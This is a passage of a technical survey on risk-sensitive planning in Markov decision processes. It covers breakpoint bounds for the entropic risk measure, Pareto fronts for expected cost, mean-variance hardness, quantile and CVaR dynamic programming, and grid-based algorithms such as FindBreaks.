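The argument about isolated zeros needs a bounded range, so Marthe also bounds the most negative breakpoint, β_min. Let π₀ be the policy that is optimal as β goes to minus infinity. It has the lowest probability of the worst return and, if several policies tie on this, the lowest probability of the next worst return, and so on. Suppose the possible returns x₀ < x₁ < … are evenly spaced at a distance δ, and let a_i(π) be the probability of x_i under π₀ minus its probability under another policy π. Then

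β_min ≥ −(1/δ) log(1 + M),

where M is the largest value of |a_i(π)| / |a₀(π)| over all i > 0 and all other policies π. With evenly spaced returns, D is a polynomial in exp(−βδ) multiplied by a power of exp(βδ), and the formula is Cauchy's classical bound on the largest root of a polynomial. For S and L the polynomial is x² − 50x + 49. The bound is −ln 51, or −3.93, and the true breakpoint is at −3.89.

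This formula fails if π₀ and another policy have the same probability of the worst return, because a₀ is then zero. Another argument in the thesis covers that case and unevenly spaced returns. It uses the lowest return to which the two policies give different probabilities. If d is the difference between those probabilities and g is the distance to the next higher return, then π₀ is better whenever β is below −(1/g) log(1/d), because the other policy's extra probability d at the lower return outweighs everything that could happen above it. For S and L, this threshold is −ln 100, about −4.61.

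In both versions, the bound depends on the logarithm of a probability. If L's loss of 2 has a probability of 1/10,000 instead of 1/100, the breakpoint moves only from −3.9 to −8.5. So even a very rare disaster doesn't necessarily push the end of the front far out. However, both bounds are impractical to compute in a large MDP because they involve the return distributions of all policies.

The number of breakpoints B satisfies

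B ≤ n · |A|^(2|X|H),

where n is the number of possible values of the return. The reasoning is short. There are at most |A|^(2|X|H) pairs of policies, and a sum of n exponentials has at most n − 1 zeros, so each pair can tie at no more than n − 1 values of β. For the single choice between S and L, with three possible returns, the bound is 12 and the true number is 1. For a shop with 11 stock levels, 11 order sizes and ten days, the factor |A|^(2|X|H) has 230 digits, whereas Marthe's algorithm found 18 policies on the front of a shop of about that size. The bound is so loose because it counts every tie between two policies, and at almost all ties some third policy is better than both.

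A similar argument with polynomials gives a minimum distance between breakpoints, which a planner could use to decide how finely to search. Marthe considers this bound useless in practice because it is too hard to compute and too small.

### How far β can move before the policy changes

A more practical theorem uses only quantities that a planner already has after solving the problem at one β. Suppose a single policy π is optimal at this β and that every reward lies between −1 and 1. For each time step t, state x and action a other than the one π chooses, let A_t(x, a) be the entropic value lost by taking a once and then following π again. For β ≠ 0, define

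Δ = (|β|/2) · min over t, x and a of A_t(x, a)/(H − t).

The policy π then remains optimal for every risk parameter between β − Δ and β + Δ.

The proof limits how fast an entropic value can change. As β increases by ε, every entropic value rises or stays the same. To see how much it can rise, write exp((β + ε)R) as exp(εR) · exp(βR). The first factor is at least exp(εm), where m is the lowest possible return. For β + ε < 0 this gives

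ERM_{β+ε}(R) ≤ (|β| · ERM_β(R) − εm) / (|β| − ε).

The best action's value does not fall, and the second-best action's value cannot exceed it until ε reaches |β| times the gap between the two values, divided by the distance from the best value to m. That distance is at most 2(H − t) when H − t steps remain, which explains the denominator in Δ. A similar inequality covers decreases in β. If no single deviation from π improves the value at the new β, then π is optimal there by the recursion.

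For a single decision, the planner can use the actual distances instead of 2(H − t). At β = −1, L's value exceeds S's by 0.558, and S's value is 1.38 above the worst return of −2. L therefore remains optimal at least until β falls by 0.558/1.38 = 0.40, to −1.40. The true breakpoint is much further away, but the planner can repeat the calculation from −1.40.

At β = 0 this method fails. The guaranteed range is proportional to |β| and shrinks to nothing, because the inequality for a decrease from β = 0 only guarantees that the new entropic value is no lower than the worst return. Marthe uses Hoeffding's lemma instead, which limits E[exp(βR)] for a return with a given mean and range. If the range has width w, the lemma implies, for β < 0,

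ERM_β(R) ≥ E[R] − |β|w²/8.

This agrees with the series expansion near β = 0, since the variance of such a return is at most w²/4. An action whose mean is higher by A therefore stays best while |β| is below 8A/w². For L and S, A is 0.48 and w is 2, so L stays best down to β = −0.96. In the full MDP, w is at most 2(H − t), and the range becomes Δ = 2 · min A_t(x, a)/(H − t)².

Both formulas take the minimum over the whole MDP, which is a weakness. With 100 steps left and β = −1, a single action that falls short of the best one by 0.01 reduces the guaranteed range to 0.00005, even if the gaps are large everywhere else. If two actions tie exactly, the theorem gives no range.

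### Discounted problems

These theorems assume that rewards count equally at every step. Much of reinforcement learning instead multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The entropic measure does not scale in the simple way the mean does, so one cannot just put γ in front of tomorrow's value. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, solve this with the identity

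ERM_β(cR) = c · ERM_{cβ}(R) for c > 0.

Moving the discount factor γ outside the entropic risk measure multiplies the risk parameter by γ, so the recursion must use βγ^t at step t. With β = −2 and γ = 0.9, the parameter is about −0.70 after ten steps and −0.20 after 22. The planner therefore becomes less cautious about later decisions, and the optimal rule can change over time even when the horizon is infinite, whereas one fixed rule is enough when the objective is the mean.

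Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, prove that with finitely many states and actions, one fixed rule is optimal for all risk parameters in some interval around zero, which includes sufficiently mild caution. The proof again uses the argument about isolated zeros. Since βγ^t eventually enters this interval, for any initial β some optimal policy follows a fixed rule from a certain step onwards. If the interval reached down to −0.2 in the example above, the policy would be following the fixed rule by step 22. Any bounded range of β therefore needs only finitely many policies. Others had stated the result earlier, but Bäuerle and colleagues found that an inequality in the original proof does not hold and supplied a new argument.

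### One action at a time

Marthe also proves that the optimal policy usually changes only locally at a breakpoint. If all rewards and transition probabilities in an MDP are drawn independently from continuous distributions, such as the uniform distribution, then with probability 1 the optimal policies on the two sides of each breakpoint differ only in the action they take in one state at one time step. For the shop, this would mean a different order for one stock level on one day.

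If two actions tie in some state at a given β, two other actions can tie at the same β in a different state or on a different day only if one of the rewards has exactly the value that balances the equation. A reward drawn from a continuous distribution takes that value with probability zero. There are only finitely many ties to consider, so the probability that any such pair of ties occurs at the same β is also zero.

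Problems that people design are often too regular for this to hold. Suppose the planner chooses between S and L on each of 100 days, with independent losses. The entropic value of the total is the sum of the daily values, so the planner switches from L to S on all 100 days at the same β, −ln 49 ≈ −3.89. The front has two policies that differ in 100 actions. If L's large loss were 2.01 instead of 2 on one day, the planner would switch at −3.85 on that day, and the front would gain a third policy. Mirror-image cells in a grid world have the same effect as identical days. Marthe's proof also assumes that new rewards are drawn for every time step, so it does not directly cover a shop with the same prices every day.

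Locality suggests a more realistic estimate of the front's size than the 230-digit bound. In a grid world with a cliff, most cells have two sensible moves, one along a short route near the edge and one along a longer route away from it. If the optimal move for each cell and time step switches only once as β varies, and each switch happens at a different β, the number of breakpoints grows in proportion to |X|H. This is only a plausibility argument, because no theorem rules out frequent switching back and forth.

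The entropic value is continuous across a breakpoint, but even a local change in the policy can make other measures jump. For example, when the planner switches from L to S, the CVaR at α = 0.1 drops from −0.2 to −1.

### A front without the best CVaR

None of these theorems limits how far the best policy on the front may fall short of the best achievable VaR or CVaR. Without further assumptions the shortfall can be as large as one likes, as another single decision shows. Action F loses 1 with probability 0.999 and 10 with probability 0.001. Action G loses 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. With x = exp(−β), the expectations are

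F: 0.999x + 0.001x¹⁰

G: 0.9 + 0.1x²

G's is lower for every x above 1, and G also has the better mean, so the entropic front for β ≤ 0 consists of G alone. But at α = 0.1, F has the better CVaR, −1.09 against G's −2. G is better under mild caution because F always loses something, and under strong caution because F can lose 10. No intermediate β isolates the worst tenth of outcomes as CVaR does. Selecting from the front therefore gives G, whose CVaR is 0.91 worse than F's, and multiplying all the losses by 1,000 makes this gap 1,000 times as large.

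A useful guarantee would therefore have to assume something about the return distributions, such as thin tails. Marthe knows of no result that relates the tightness of EVaR to the distribution, and leaves open whether anyone can prove a relevant error bound for the front in a general class of MDPs.

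## Theorems on variance, quantiles, CVaR and expected cost

Since the entropic front can lack the policy with the best CVaR, a planner may prefer to compute the front for the measure they care about. The difficulty depends mainly on how that measure relates to averages. An expected cost is an average over outcomes. A threshold probability becomes an average on the augmented state, and VaR and CVaR follow from families of such averages. Variance is the hardest of these measures because it contains the square of an average.

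### Expected cost

Many safety requirements concern a quantity other than the reward, such as energy use or damage. If every step has a cost as well as a reward, the planner can look for policies that are Pareto-optimal for expected total reward and expected total cost. The probability of failure is the expected total cost when the system incurs a cost of 1 the first time it fails and no other costs.

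Suppose a delivery robot travels along two stretches of road and can drive slowly or fast on each. Driving fast on the first stretch saves 4 minutes and causes 1 euro of damage on average. On the second it saves 2 minutes and causes 2 euros of damage. The four deterministic policies are:

| Fast on | Minutes saved | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 4 | 1 |
| second only | 2 | 2 |
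| both | 6 | 3 |

Driving fast on only the second stretch is worse on both counts than driving fast on only the first. If the robot may randomise, the achievable pairs fill the parallelogram with these four corners, and the front runs along two of its sides, from (0, 0) to (4, 1) to (6, 3).

Every finite MDP has this kind of geometry. A policy determines how often the process takes each action in each state. These frequencies satisfy linear equations, because the process must enter each state as often as it leaves it. The possible frequencies therefore form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of the frequencies, so the achievable pairs also form a convex polytope with deterministic policies at its corners. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and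 Shroff, 2024) proves this for discounted rewards and uses it to trace the front exactly.

Their method relies on the fact that the two policies at the ends of an edge almost always differ in only one state. This is because edges are straight. If two deterministic policies differ in one state and the planner randomises between their actions there, the expected reward and cost move along a straight line as the probability of choosing one of the actions goes from 0 to 1. If the policies differ in two states, the choice in one state usually changes how often the process visits the other, and the path bends.

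The algorithm first solves one ordinary MDP, with arbitrary positive weights on the objectives, to find a corner of the front. It then evaluates every policy that differs from this one in a single action, drops the dominated ones and computes the convex hull of the current corner and the remaining policies. The Pareto-optimal faces of this hull that touch the current corner are also faces of the true front. The algorithm adds their other corners to a queue, repeats these steps for each, and stops when the queue is empty. For the robot, a search that starts at (4, 1) finds (0, 0) and (6, 3) by changing one action each. From either of those corners, the only single change that doesn't lead back to (4, 1) leads to (2, 2), which (4, 1) dominates.

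Each corner requires |X|(|A| − 1) policy evaluations, or 110 for a shop with 11 stock levels and 11 order sizes. An older method, optimistic linear support, solves a new MDP for each corner instead. Li and colleagues recovered every face of the front in MDPs with five or eight states, five to seven actions and three objectives. But the total work is proportional to the number of corners, which has no general upper bound except the number of deterministic policies.

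With three or more objectives, the corners alone do not determine the front. A corner can belong to a Pareto-optimal edge even when none of the larger faces around it is Pareto-optimal, so the algorithm also checks the lower-dimensional faces. With two objectives, joining neighbouring corners is enough.

The one-state property can fail when exchange rates coincide. If driving fast on the second stretch also saved 4 minutes for 1 euro, the front would be a single edge from (0, 0) to (8, 2), whose ends differ in both actions. This exception does not arise for the polytope of frequencies, for which Luo and Pappas prove the property in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026). The robot's frequencies form a square, and neighbouring corners differ in one action whatever the rewards are. Their results cover long-run average costs when,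 under every policy, the process eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting.

A planner who maximises a weighted sum never needs to randomise, because a deterministic policy at some corner of the front is always optimal. Randomising can help when there is a fixed limit on expected cost. If the robot may cause at most 2 euros of expected damage, the best deterministic policy saves 4 minutes. The robot can save 5 minutes by always driving fast on the first stretch and driving fast on the second stretch half of the time. It randomises only on the second stretch because the policies at the two neighbouring corners differ only in their action there.

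In a longer process, the right probability depends on how often each policy visits the state where they differ. Let ν₁ and ν₂ be the long-run shares of time that the two policies spend in that state. To reach the point on the edge that gives weight b to the first policy's costs and 1 − b to the second's, the planner takes the first policy's action with probability

bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂).

For example, with b = 0.5, ν₁ = 0.2 and ν₂ = 0.3, the probability is 0.4. Luo and Pappas also show that if the planner's overall score gets strictly worse whenever any of K costs rises, some mixture of at most K deterministic policies on the front is optimal, even if the score is not a weighted sum. They apply their results to a sensor that decides when to transmit. In this problem, every corner of the front is a threshold rule, so they obtain the whole front without solving any MDP.

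The tracing method extends to threshold probabilities if the planner uses the augmented state and assigns a cost of 1 at the end of any episode whose return R is at most T. The exact front between the mean return and P(R ≤ T) is then an expected-cost front on a larger state space.

### Variance

The variance seems to call for the same treatment. The second moment E[R²] is an expected cost on the augmented state, with a charge of c² at the end. But

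Var[R] = E[R²] − (E[R])²,

and the squared mean is not an average over outcomes. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that maximising the mean under a limit on the variance is NP-hard. No algorithm can then solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Their proof uses an MDP to encode the question of whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, 3, 5, 6 and 8 can be split this way because 3 + 8 = 5 + 6. For long lists of large numbers, this question is NP-hard. In the MDP, half of the episodes end immediately with a return of 0. The others pass through one state for each number, where the planner either adds the number to the return or subtracts it. Since half of the episodes return 0, the variance can be zero only if all the others return 0 too, which requires the added numbers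 to have the same sum as the subtracted ones. An efficient test for whether a zero-variance policy exists would therefore answer this question for any list.

This proof relies on large numbers. For Markov policies, Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when the numbers are small. This second proof uses only rewards of 0, 1 and −1, and encodes whether a logical formula can be true. The process first moves at random to one of the formula's clauses. There the planner picks a variable to make the clause true, and receives 1 if the clause contains the variable or −1 if it contains the variable's negation. The process then moves to that variable's state, where the planner must cancel the earlier reward. A Markov policy cannot depend on the earlier reward, so it can cancel it every time only if all the clauses that use the variable need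 it to have the same truth value. A policy that tracked the accumulated reward could always cancel it.

Tracking the accumulated reward can also improve the result. Suppose the first step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the second step the planner chooses a reward of 0 or 1. A planner who takes 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1 always finishes with a total of 1, so the variance is zero, which no Markov policy can achieve. The example also suggests why someone might object to variance as a measure of risk, because after a first reward of 1 the planner turns down a sure gain to keep the total from rising.

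Approximation is feasible when the rewards are whole numbers between −K and K. The accumulated reward then has at most 2KH + 1 possible values, and on the augmented state the achievable pairs of mean and second moment form a convex polygon. Mannor and Tsitsiklis divide the range of possible means into narrow intervals and find the smallest second moment in each by linear programming. Subtracting the square of the interval's upper end gives an estimate of the smallest variance. For any tolerances ε and ν, and any required mean λ, the final estimate v̂ satisfies

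v*(λ − ν) − ε ≤ v̂(λ) ≤ v*(λ + ν) + ε,

where v*(λ) is the true minimum variance for a mean of at least λ. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, H, K, 1/ε and 1/ν. Such an algorithm is pseudopolynomial, because its time grows with the size of the rewards and not just with their number of digits. With K = 10, H = 10 and both tolerances equal to 1, the intervals are 1/300 wide and the method solves about 60,000 linear programs. For fractional rewards, the planner can first round them down to multiples of a small δ, which changes the mean by at most Hδ and the second moment by at most 2KH²δ.

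A more common approach is to maximise the mean minus λ times the variance and to vary the weight λ. Like the weighted sums of mean and CVaR discussed earlier, this finds only policies on the convex hull of the achievable pairs. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a one-step example in which action a always returns 0, while action b has mean 1 and variance 1. If the planner chooses b with probability p, the mean is p and the variance is p + p(1 − p) = 2p − p², where the p(1 − p) term arises because the two actions have different means. Both the mean and the variance rise with p, so every value of p is Pareto-optimal. Under a variance limit of 0.5, for example, the best choice is p = 0.293, whereas the only permitted deterministic action is a, with a mean of 0. But the weighted objective p − λ(2p − p²) is convex in p, so for every weight λ its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1, and the method never finds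 the policies in between.

Even a single weight is difficult. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, start from the fact that the variance is the minimum over y of E[(R − y)²], which it reaches when y is the mean. The problem therefore becomes

max over y of max over policies of E[ R − λ(R − y)² ].

For a fixed y, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP on the augmented state. The algorithm alternates between setting y to the mean of the current policy and finding the best policy for that y. Each change of policy improves the objective, and the algorithm stops at a local optimum after finitely many steps.

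The local optimum may not be the global one, because the inner maximum, as a function of y, is made up of several concave pieces and can have several peaks. In the example with a and b, take λ = 0.8. Action b scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a scores 0. If the algorithm starts with a, it sets y = 0. With this y, b scores 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so the algorithm keeps a and stops.

Xia and Yu guarantee a global optimum if the state and action spaces are convex and the transitions and rewards are linear in the state and action. Multi-period portfolio selection meets these conditions, and their method reproduces the known solution. In their inventory example, the method found local optima. They also prove that some optimal policy for a fixed weight is deterministic, though it may depend on past rewards. So running the algorithm for many weights gives a set of candidate deterministic policies but misses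 the randomized policies that a variance limit may require.

### Quantiles

Quantiles are easier, because a single backward sweep can find the best VaR for every α. Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, define a value function v_t(x, α), the highest VaR at level α that any policy can achieve from state x and time t onwards. It satisfies

v_t(x, α) = max over a and q of min over x′ of [ r(x, a, x′) + v_{t+1}(x′, q(x′)) ],

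subject to Σ p(x′ | x, a) q(x′) ≤ α.

The level α is the share of outcomes that the planner may ignore. The planner divides this share among the next states, ignoring a share q(x′) of the outcomes in x′. If q(x′) is 1, the planner ignores x′ entirely, and the minimum excludes it. The worst remaining next state determines the value.

This solves the earlier example in which plain dynamic programming failed. In that example, the return is 1 with probability 2/3, and otherwise the planner reaches state U and chooses between a sure 0.5 and a fair gamble on 1 or 0. In U, the sure 0.5 is better at levels below 1/2, while the gamble has a VaR of 1 at levels of 1/2 and above. To secure a VaR of 1 from the start, the planner must ignore the gamble's losing outcome, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. This is within the budget at α = 0.25, so the planner gambles in U. The best VaR is therefore 0.5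 for α below 1/6 and 1 for α of 1/6 or more.

The inner maximisation is simple for a finite MDP because v is a step function of α. The algorithm starts with every q(x′) at zero and repeatedly raises q(x′) for the next state x′ with the lowest value. If that state has probability 0.5 and its value stays at 8 up to level 0.4, the combined value stays at 8 up to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. One run produces the result for all α.

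If the rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, the sweep takes on the order of |A| · |X| · H · max(KH, |X|) operations. For the shop with 11 stock levels, 11 order sizes, 100 days and K = 10, this is about 12 million, roughly 90 times as many as for the mean. With fractional rewards, the number of steps in v can grow exponentially with the horizon. Li and colleagues suggest either rounding the rewards or storing v only at evenly spaced levels, for example 10,000.

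To follow the optimal policy, the planner updates the level after each transition to q(x′), where x′ is the state reached. The current state and level then determine the next action. A planner who starts at α = 0.5 and earns a lot early usually continues at a lower level and acts more cautiously.

The budget constraint contains the transition probabilities, which a learning program may not know. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, remove it with a random level. For each action, they take the VaR at level α of

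r(x, a) + γ · v(x′, u),

where x′ is the random next state, γ is the discount factor and u is an independent random number between 0 and 1. This works because the quantile of a distribution at a uniformly random level is itself a draw from that distribution. In the example above, the best quantile in U is 0.5 for half of the values of u and 1 for the other half. Counting the 2/3 chance of bypassing U, the result is 0.5 with probability 1/6 and 1 otherwise. Its VaR at α = 0.25 is again 1.

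A version of Q-learning, the standard method for learning the value of each action from experience, can estimate this quantity from sampled transitions. Hau and colleagues divide the levels into a finite grid and smooth the loss function so that the solution is unique. They prove that, under the usual conditions on step sizes, the estimates converge to the solution of the smoothed problem on the grid, which approximates the exact front.

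On each of seven small test problems, the dynamic program with 4,096 levels found a policy whose 25% quantile was at least as high as that of every competitor. In a gambling problem, its policy had a 25% quantile of 4.78, compared with 3.14 for the policy with the best mean and 2.82 for the policy that maximised EVaR.

As noted earlier, threshold probabilities also settle VaR. Let F_t(x, b) be the lowest probability, over all policies, that the remaining return is at most b. Then

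F_t(x, b) = min over a of Σ p(x′ | x, a) · F_{t+1}(x′, b − r(x, a, x′)).

The number b is the remaining target, which is the threshold minus the reward accumulated so far. One sweep covers every threshold. The best VaR at level α is the smallest b for which F_0(x, b) exceeds α. In the example, F_0 is 0 for b below 0.5, 1/6 for b from 0.5 up to 1, and 1 for b at or above 1. The best VaR is therefore 0.5 for α below 1/6 and 1 otherwise, as before.

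The two methods thus compute the same curve with its axes exchanged. The threshold version needs only ordinary averages and doesn't divide a budget, so standard MDP software can handle it. A planner who is interested in one α and solves for one threshold at a time can use binary search. With integer rewards from −10 to 10 and 100 steps, there are 2,001 possible totals, so 11 threshold problems suffice. In the quantile version, levels always lie between 0 and 1, so they are easier to put on a grid than totals of unknown range. Both methods are affected by the growth in the number of distinct totals when rewards are fractional.

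### CVaR

Value iteration for CVaR on a state that includes a running risk level can produce a suboptimal policy, as Hau and colleagues showed with counterexamples in 2023. Chow and colleagues had proposed this method in 2015 to obtain one policy that is optimal from every starting risk level. The method uses a correct decomposition, in which the CVaR of a fixed policy is the lowest reweighted average of the CVaRs in the next states. Reweighting state x′ by a factor ξ(x′) changes the risk level there from α to α · ξ(x′).

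*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) proves that in some MDPs no single policy of this kind is optimal from every starting level. It uses one of the counterexamples from 2023, in which the process moves to state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and the agent has a choice only in s₁, between three actions. From the start, a₂ has the best CVaR for α below 0.375, a₃ for α between 0.375 and 0.6875, and a₁ for higher α. The returns in the following table reproduce these switching points if the return from s₂ is always 0.

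| Action in s₁ | Return after s₁ | CVaR at α = 0.25 | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −8 with probability 1/4, otherwise 4 | −4 | −2 | **−0.67** |
| a₂ | −2 | **−2** | −2 | −1.33 |
| a₃ | −3 or 1, equally likely | −3 | **−1.5** | −1 |

The planner's risk level in s₁ is the share of outcomes there that belong to the worst α of all outcomes. At α = 0.25, the best action is a₂. Its return of −2 is lower than the 0 from s₂, so the worst quarter of all outcomes lies in s₁. That quarter makes up half of the outcomes in s₁, so the risk level there is 0.5.

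At α = 0.5 the best action is a₃. The worst half of the outcomes consists of the returns of −3, which are a quarter of all outcomes, and some of the zeros from s₂. It includes half of the outcomes in s₁, so the level there is again 0.5. At α = 0.75 the best action is a₁. The worst three quarters consist of the returns of −8 (one eighth of all outcomes), all the zeros (one half) and some of the fours (one eighth). The part from s₁ is a quarter of all outcomes, or half of the outcomes in s₁, so the level is again 0.5.

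To be optimal from all three starting levels, a policy would have to take a₂, a₃ and a₁ in the same state at the same level. Godbout and Durand's proof covers only deterministic policies, but randomising would not help here, because the CVaR of a random choice of action is at most the weighted average of the actions' CVaRs.

With these returns, value iteration fails at α = 0.5 for a related reason. From s₁, a₃ is not the best action at any level, because a₂ has a higher CVaR up to level 0.5 and a₁ has a higher CVaR above it. The recursion therefore never picks a₃. It can return a₂, whose true CVaR is −2, and it computes a value of −1, although no policy achieves more than −1.5.

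The reported value is too high because the recursion uses a level of 0.5 in s₁. When the policy takes a₂ there, the worst half of all outcomes is the half that passes through s₁, so the correct level is 1. But at level 1 the policy would take a₁. No assignment of levels is consistent with both the policy's actions and its worst outcomes. Godbout and Durand prove that the recursion evaluates a policy correctly exactly when a consistent assignment exists, and otherwise overestimates the CVaR.

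The counterexample undermines the claim by Chow and colleagues that one run yields a policy for every risk level, as well as later methods that rely on this claim. The decomposition still holds for a fixed policy. A Markov policy takes the same action at every risk level, so a consistent assignment always exists and the recursion computes the policy's CVaR exactly. A planner can therefore use the recursion to evaluate the policies on the entropic front.

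Augmentation with accumulated reward survives too. Godbout and Durand describe it as limited to one starting level at a time, and they advise practitioners to train a separate policy for each risk level of interest. For a known model with a manageable number of totals, this is more work than necessary. The equivalent form of CVaR given earlier uses the expected shortfall below a target z, E[max(z − R, 0)]. Let U_t(x, b) be the smallest expected shortfall of the remaining return below b. Then

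U_t(x, b) = min over a of Σ p(x′ | x, a) · U_{t+1}(x′, b − r(x, a, x′)),

with U_H(x, b) = max(b, 0), and the best CVaR is

max over z of [ z − U_0(x, z)/α ].

The recursion does not contain α, so one sweep over all remaining targets is enough for every risk level, and α affects only the choice of the starting target z. In the example, the best starting targets for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are −2, 0 and 4. In s₁, the action with the smallest expected shortfall is a₂ for a target of −2, a₃ for 0 and a₁ for 4. The remaining target distinguishes the three cases that share the same risk level.

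If all rewards are whole numbers, the planner needs to consider only whole-number targets z. Between two neighbouring whole numbers, each policy's shortfall changes linearly with z, so some whole number always attains the maximum over z. There are at most 2KH + 1 such targets, and the running time is pseudopolynomial, as it is for VaR.

### The fronts compared

In the table, "small whole-number rewards" means that the work grows with the size of the rewards.

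| Measure | Front | Is the full front tractable? | Policy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Mean return against expected cost | Yes, exactly, if the number of corners is moderate | Deterministic Markov at corners; randomised between them |
| Entropic risk | All β | Yes, if the number of breakpoints is moderate | Deterministic Markov |
| Variance | Mean return against variance | Not exactly in polynomial time unless P = NP; approximately for small whole-number rewards | Randomised, with accumulated reward |
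| Threshold probability | All T | Yes, for small whole-number rewards | Deterministic, with remaining target |
| VaR | All α | Yes, for small whole-number rewards | Deterministic, with risk level or remaining target |
| CVaR | All α | Yes, for small whole-number rewards | Deterministic, with remaining target; a running risk level is not enough |

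## Algorithms and their measured cost

A sweep for one β takes about as much computation as a sweep for the mean, so the computation needed for the front depends mainly on how many values of β the planner has to try.

### A grid of risk parameters

In their work on discounted MDPs, Hau and colleagues looked for something more limited than the front: the policy with the best EVaR at a single risk level α. They solve the entropic problem for a list of β values and keep the policy from the β at which

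h(β) = max over policies of ERM_β(R) − (log α)/β

is highest. They use a grid because h can have several peaks, as the example of S and L showed.

Let w be the width of the range of possible returns and δ the accuracy that the planner wants for EVaR. The first grid value is β₁ = −8δ/w², and the later ones satisfy

1/|β_{k+1}| = 1/|β_k| − δ/log(1/α),

so their reciprocals are evenly spaced. The values of β themselves lie close together near zero and far apart at the cautious end. The grid stops at |β| = log(1/α)/δ.

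This spacing keeps the error below δ. As caution increases, the entropic value in h falls and the penalty log(1/α)/|β| shrinks. The penalty shrinks by exactly δ from one grid value to the next, so between them h can exceed its value at the less cautious one by at most δ. Between 0 and β₁, Hoeffding's lemma limits the fall in the entropic value to |β₁|w²/8, which equals δ. Beyond the last grid value, the remaining penalty is only δ.

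Because the spacing is even, the grid has about w² log(1/α)/(8δ²) values, so halving δ quadruples the number of problems to solve. Hau and colleagues prove a slightly looser bound, with an extra factor of log(1/δ). For S and L, with w = 2, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the grid has 116 values between −0.2 and −23. The first 110 return L and the last six return S.

An infinite horizon has no last step to work backwards from, so Hau and colleagues solve the entropic problem for the first T′ steps and then follow the policy with the best mean return. Because discounting makes the planner less cautious over time, the loss is at most |β|γ^{2T′}w²/8. If the planner acted arbitrarily after step T′, the loss would shrink only in proportion to γ^{T′}, so the same accuracy would take about twice as many steps.

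The tests covered five small problems, including machine replacement, stock control and a gambling game. The tolerance was typically about a tenth of the range of values, and most problems needed 20 to 50 entropic solves. The full grid took 1 to 6.4 seconds, compared with at most 0.24 seconds for a single β. Value iteration for CVaR with a running risk level took 15 seconds to 13 minutes.

Hau and colleagues also point out a possible way to reduce computation. Since the parameter shrinks to βγ^t at step t, a sweep for β = −0.5 with γ = 0.9 also computes values for −0.45 at step 1 and −0.405 at step 2. If the horizon is long, the planner can use these as approximate solutions for less caution, with a small error because each has fewer steps left.

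This shortcut depends on discounting. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) studies undiscounted problems that eventually end under every policy, such as a robot's journey to a destination. Here β is the same at every step, so a sweep solves the problem for only one value of β. But for each β at which the optimal value is finite, there is an optimal policy that never changes over time, so the planner needs to store only one action per state. The value can be minus infinity if β is too far below zero. For example, if every step costs 1 and the process ends after each step with probability 1/2, a total cost of n has probability 2^{−n}, so E[exp(βR)] is infinite for every β at or below −ln 2, or about −0.69.

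For threshold probabilities, Marthe uses an evenly spaced grid of β values. The planner can shift the rewards so that the threshold is T = 0. If returns lie between −H and H, changing β by s changes exp(βR) by at most a factor of exp(sH). A spacing of 2 log(1.01)/H puts every β within log(1.01)/H of a grid value, so the best Chernoff bound on the grid is within 1% of the best overall. With ten steps and a lowest β of −10, this grid takes about 5,000 entropic solves.

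Marthe derives the lower end of the grid from a lower bound on the risk. Suppose that under every policy the return is at most some negative number a with probability at least p. Then E[exp(βR)] is at least p · exp(βa), which exceeds 1 once β is below log(1/p)/a. The planner can stop there because a bound above 1 is useless for a probability.

### Solving for the breakpoints directly

With both grids, the planner computes the same few policies repeatedly. Computing the breakpoints directly seems better. The two neighbouring policies have equal entropic values at a breakpoint, so the planner could solve for the β that makes them equal.

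One obstacle is that a third policy may be best between the two already found. Suppose we add an action N to S and L that loses 1 with probability 0.1, loses 2 with probability 0.005 and otherwise loses nothing. With x = exp(−β), its expectation is 0.895 + 0.1x + 0.005x². This is lower than L's when x is above 19 and lower than S's when x is between 1 and 79. L is therefore best down to β = −2.94, N from there to −4.37, and S below that. A planner who knew only that L is best at 0 and S at −8 would set those two equal and get −3.89, which is no longer a breakpoint because N is better than both there.

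To rule out such cases, the planner would have to compare L with every other policy, which is feasible only in the smallest MDPs. Finding the same policy at two values of β does not rule them out either, as the example of J and K showed.

The equations are also hard to solve. For S, L and N they are quadratic because the losses are 0, 1 and 2. In general, the planner has to find every root of a sum of exponentials Σ a_i exp(βx_i) with many different returns x_i. The roots have no convenient formula, and their number is hard to predict. If the returns are evenly spaced, a change of variable turns the sum into a polynomial, for which good solvers exist, but Marthe warns that converting the roots back to β can make the errors significant. Setting up an equation also requires the full return distributions of both policies. Without them, the planner must evaluate both policies again for each trial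 value of β.

### FindBreaks

Marthe and colleagues avoid these equations with a search procedure called FindBreaks. It relies on the theorem that guarantees a range of β around each solved value within which the best choice cannot change. For a single decision, where the planner knows the return distribution of every action, the steps are:

1. At β = 0, find the action with the best mean and its lead A over the second best. Move to β = −8A/w².
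2. Compute the entropic value of every action at the current β.
3. If the best action is not the same as at the previous β, record a breakpoint.
4. Take the gap between the best and the second-best value. Lower β by |β| · gap/w or by a minimum step ε, whichever is larger.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when β reaches a chosen lower limit.

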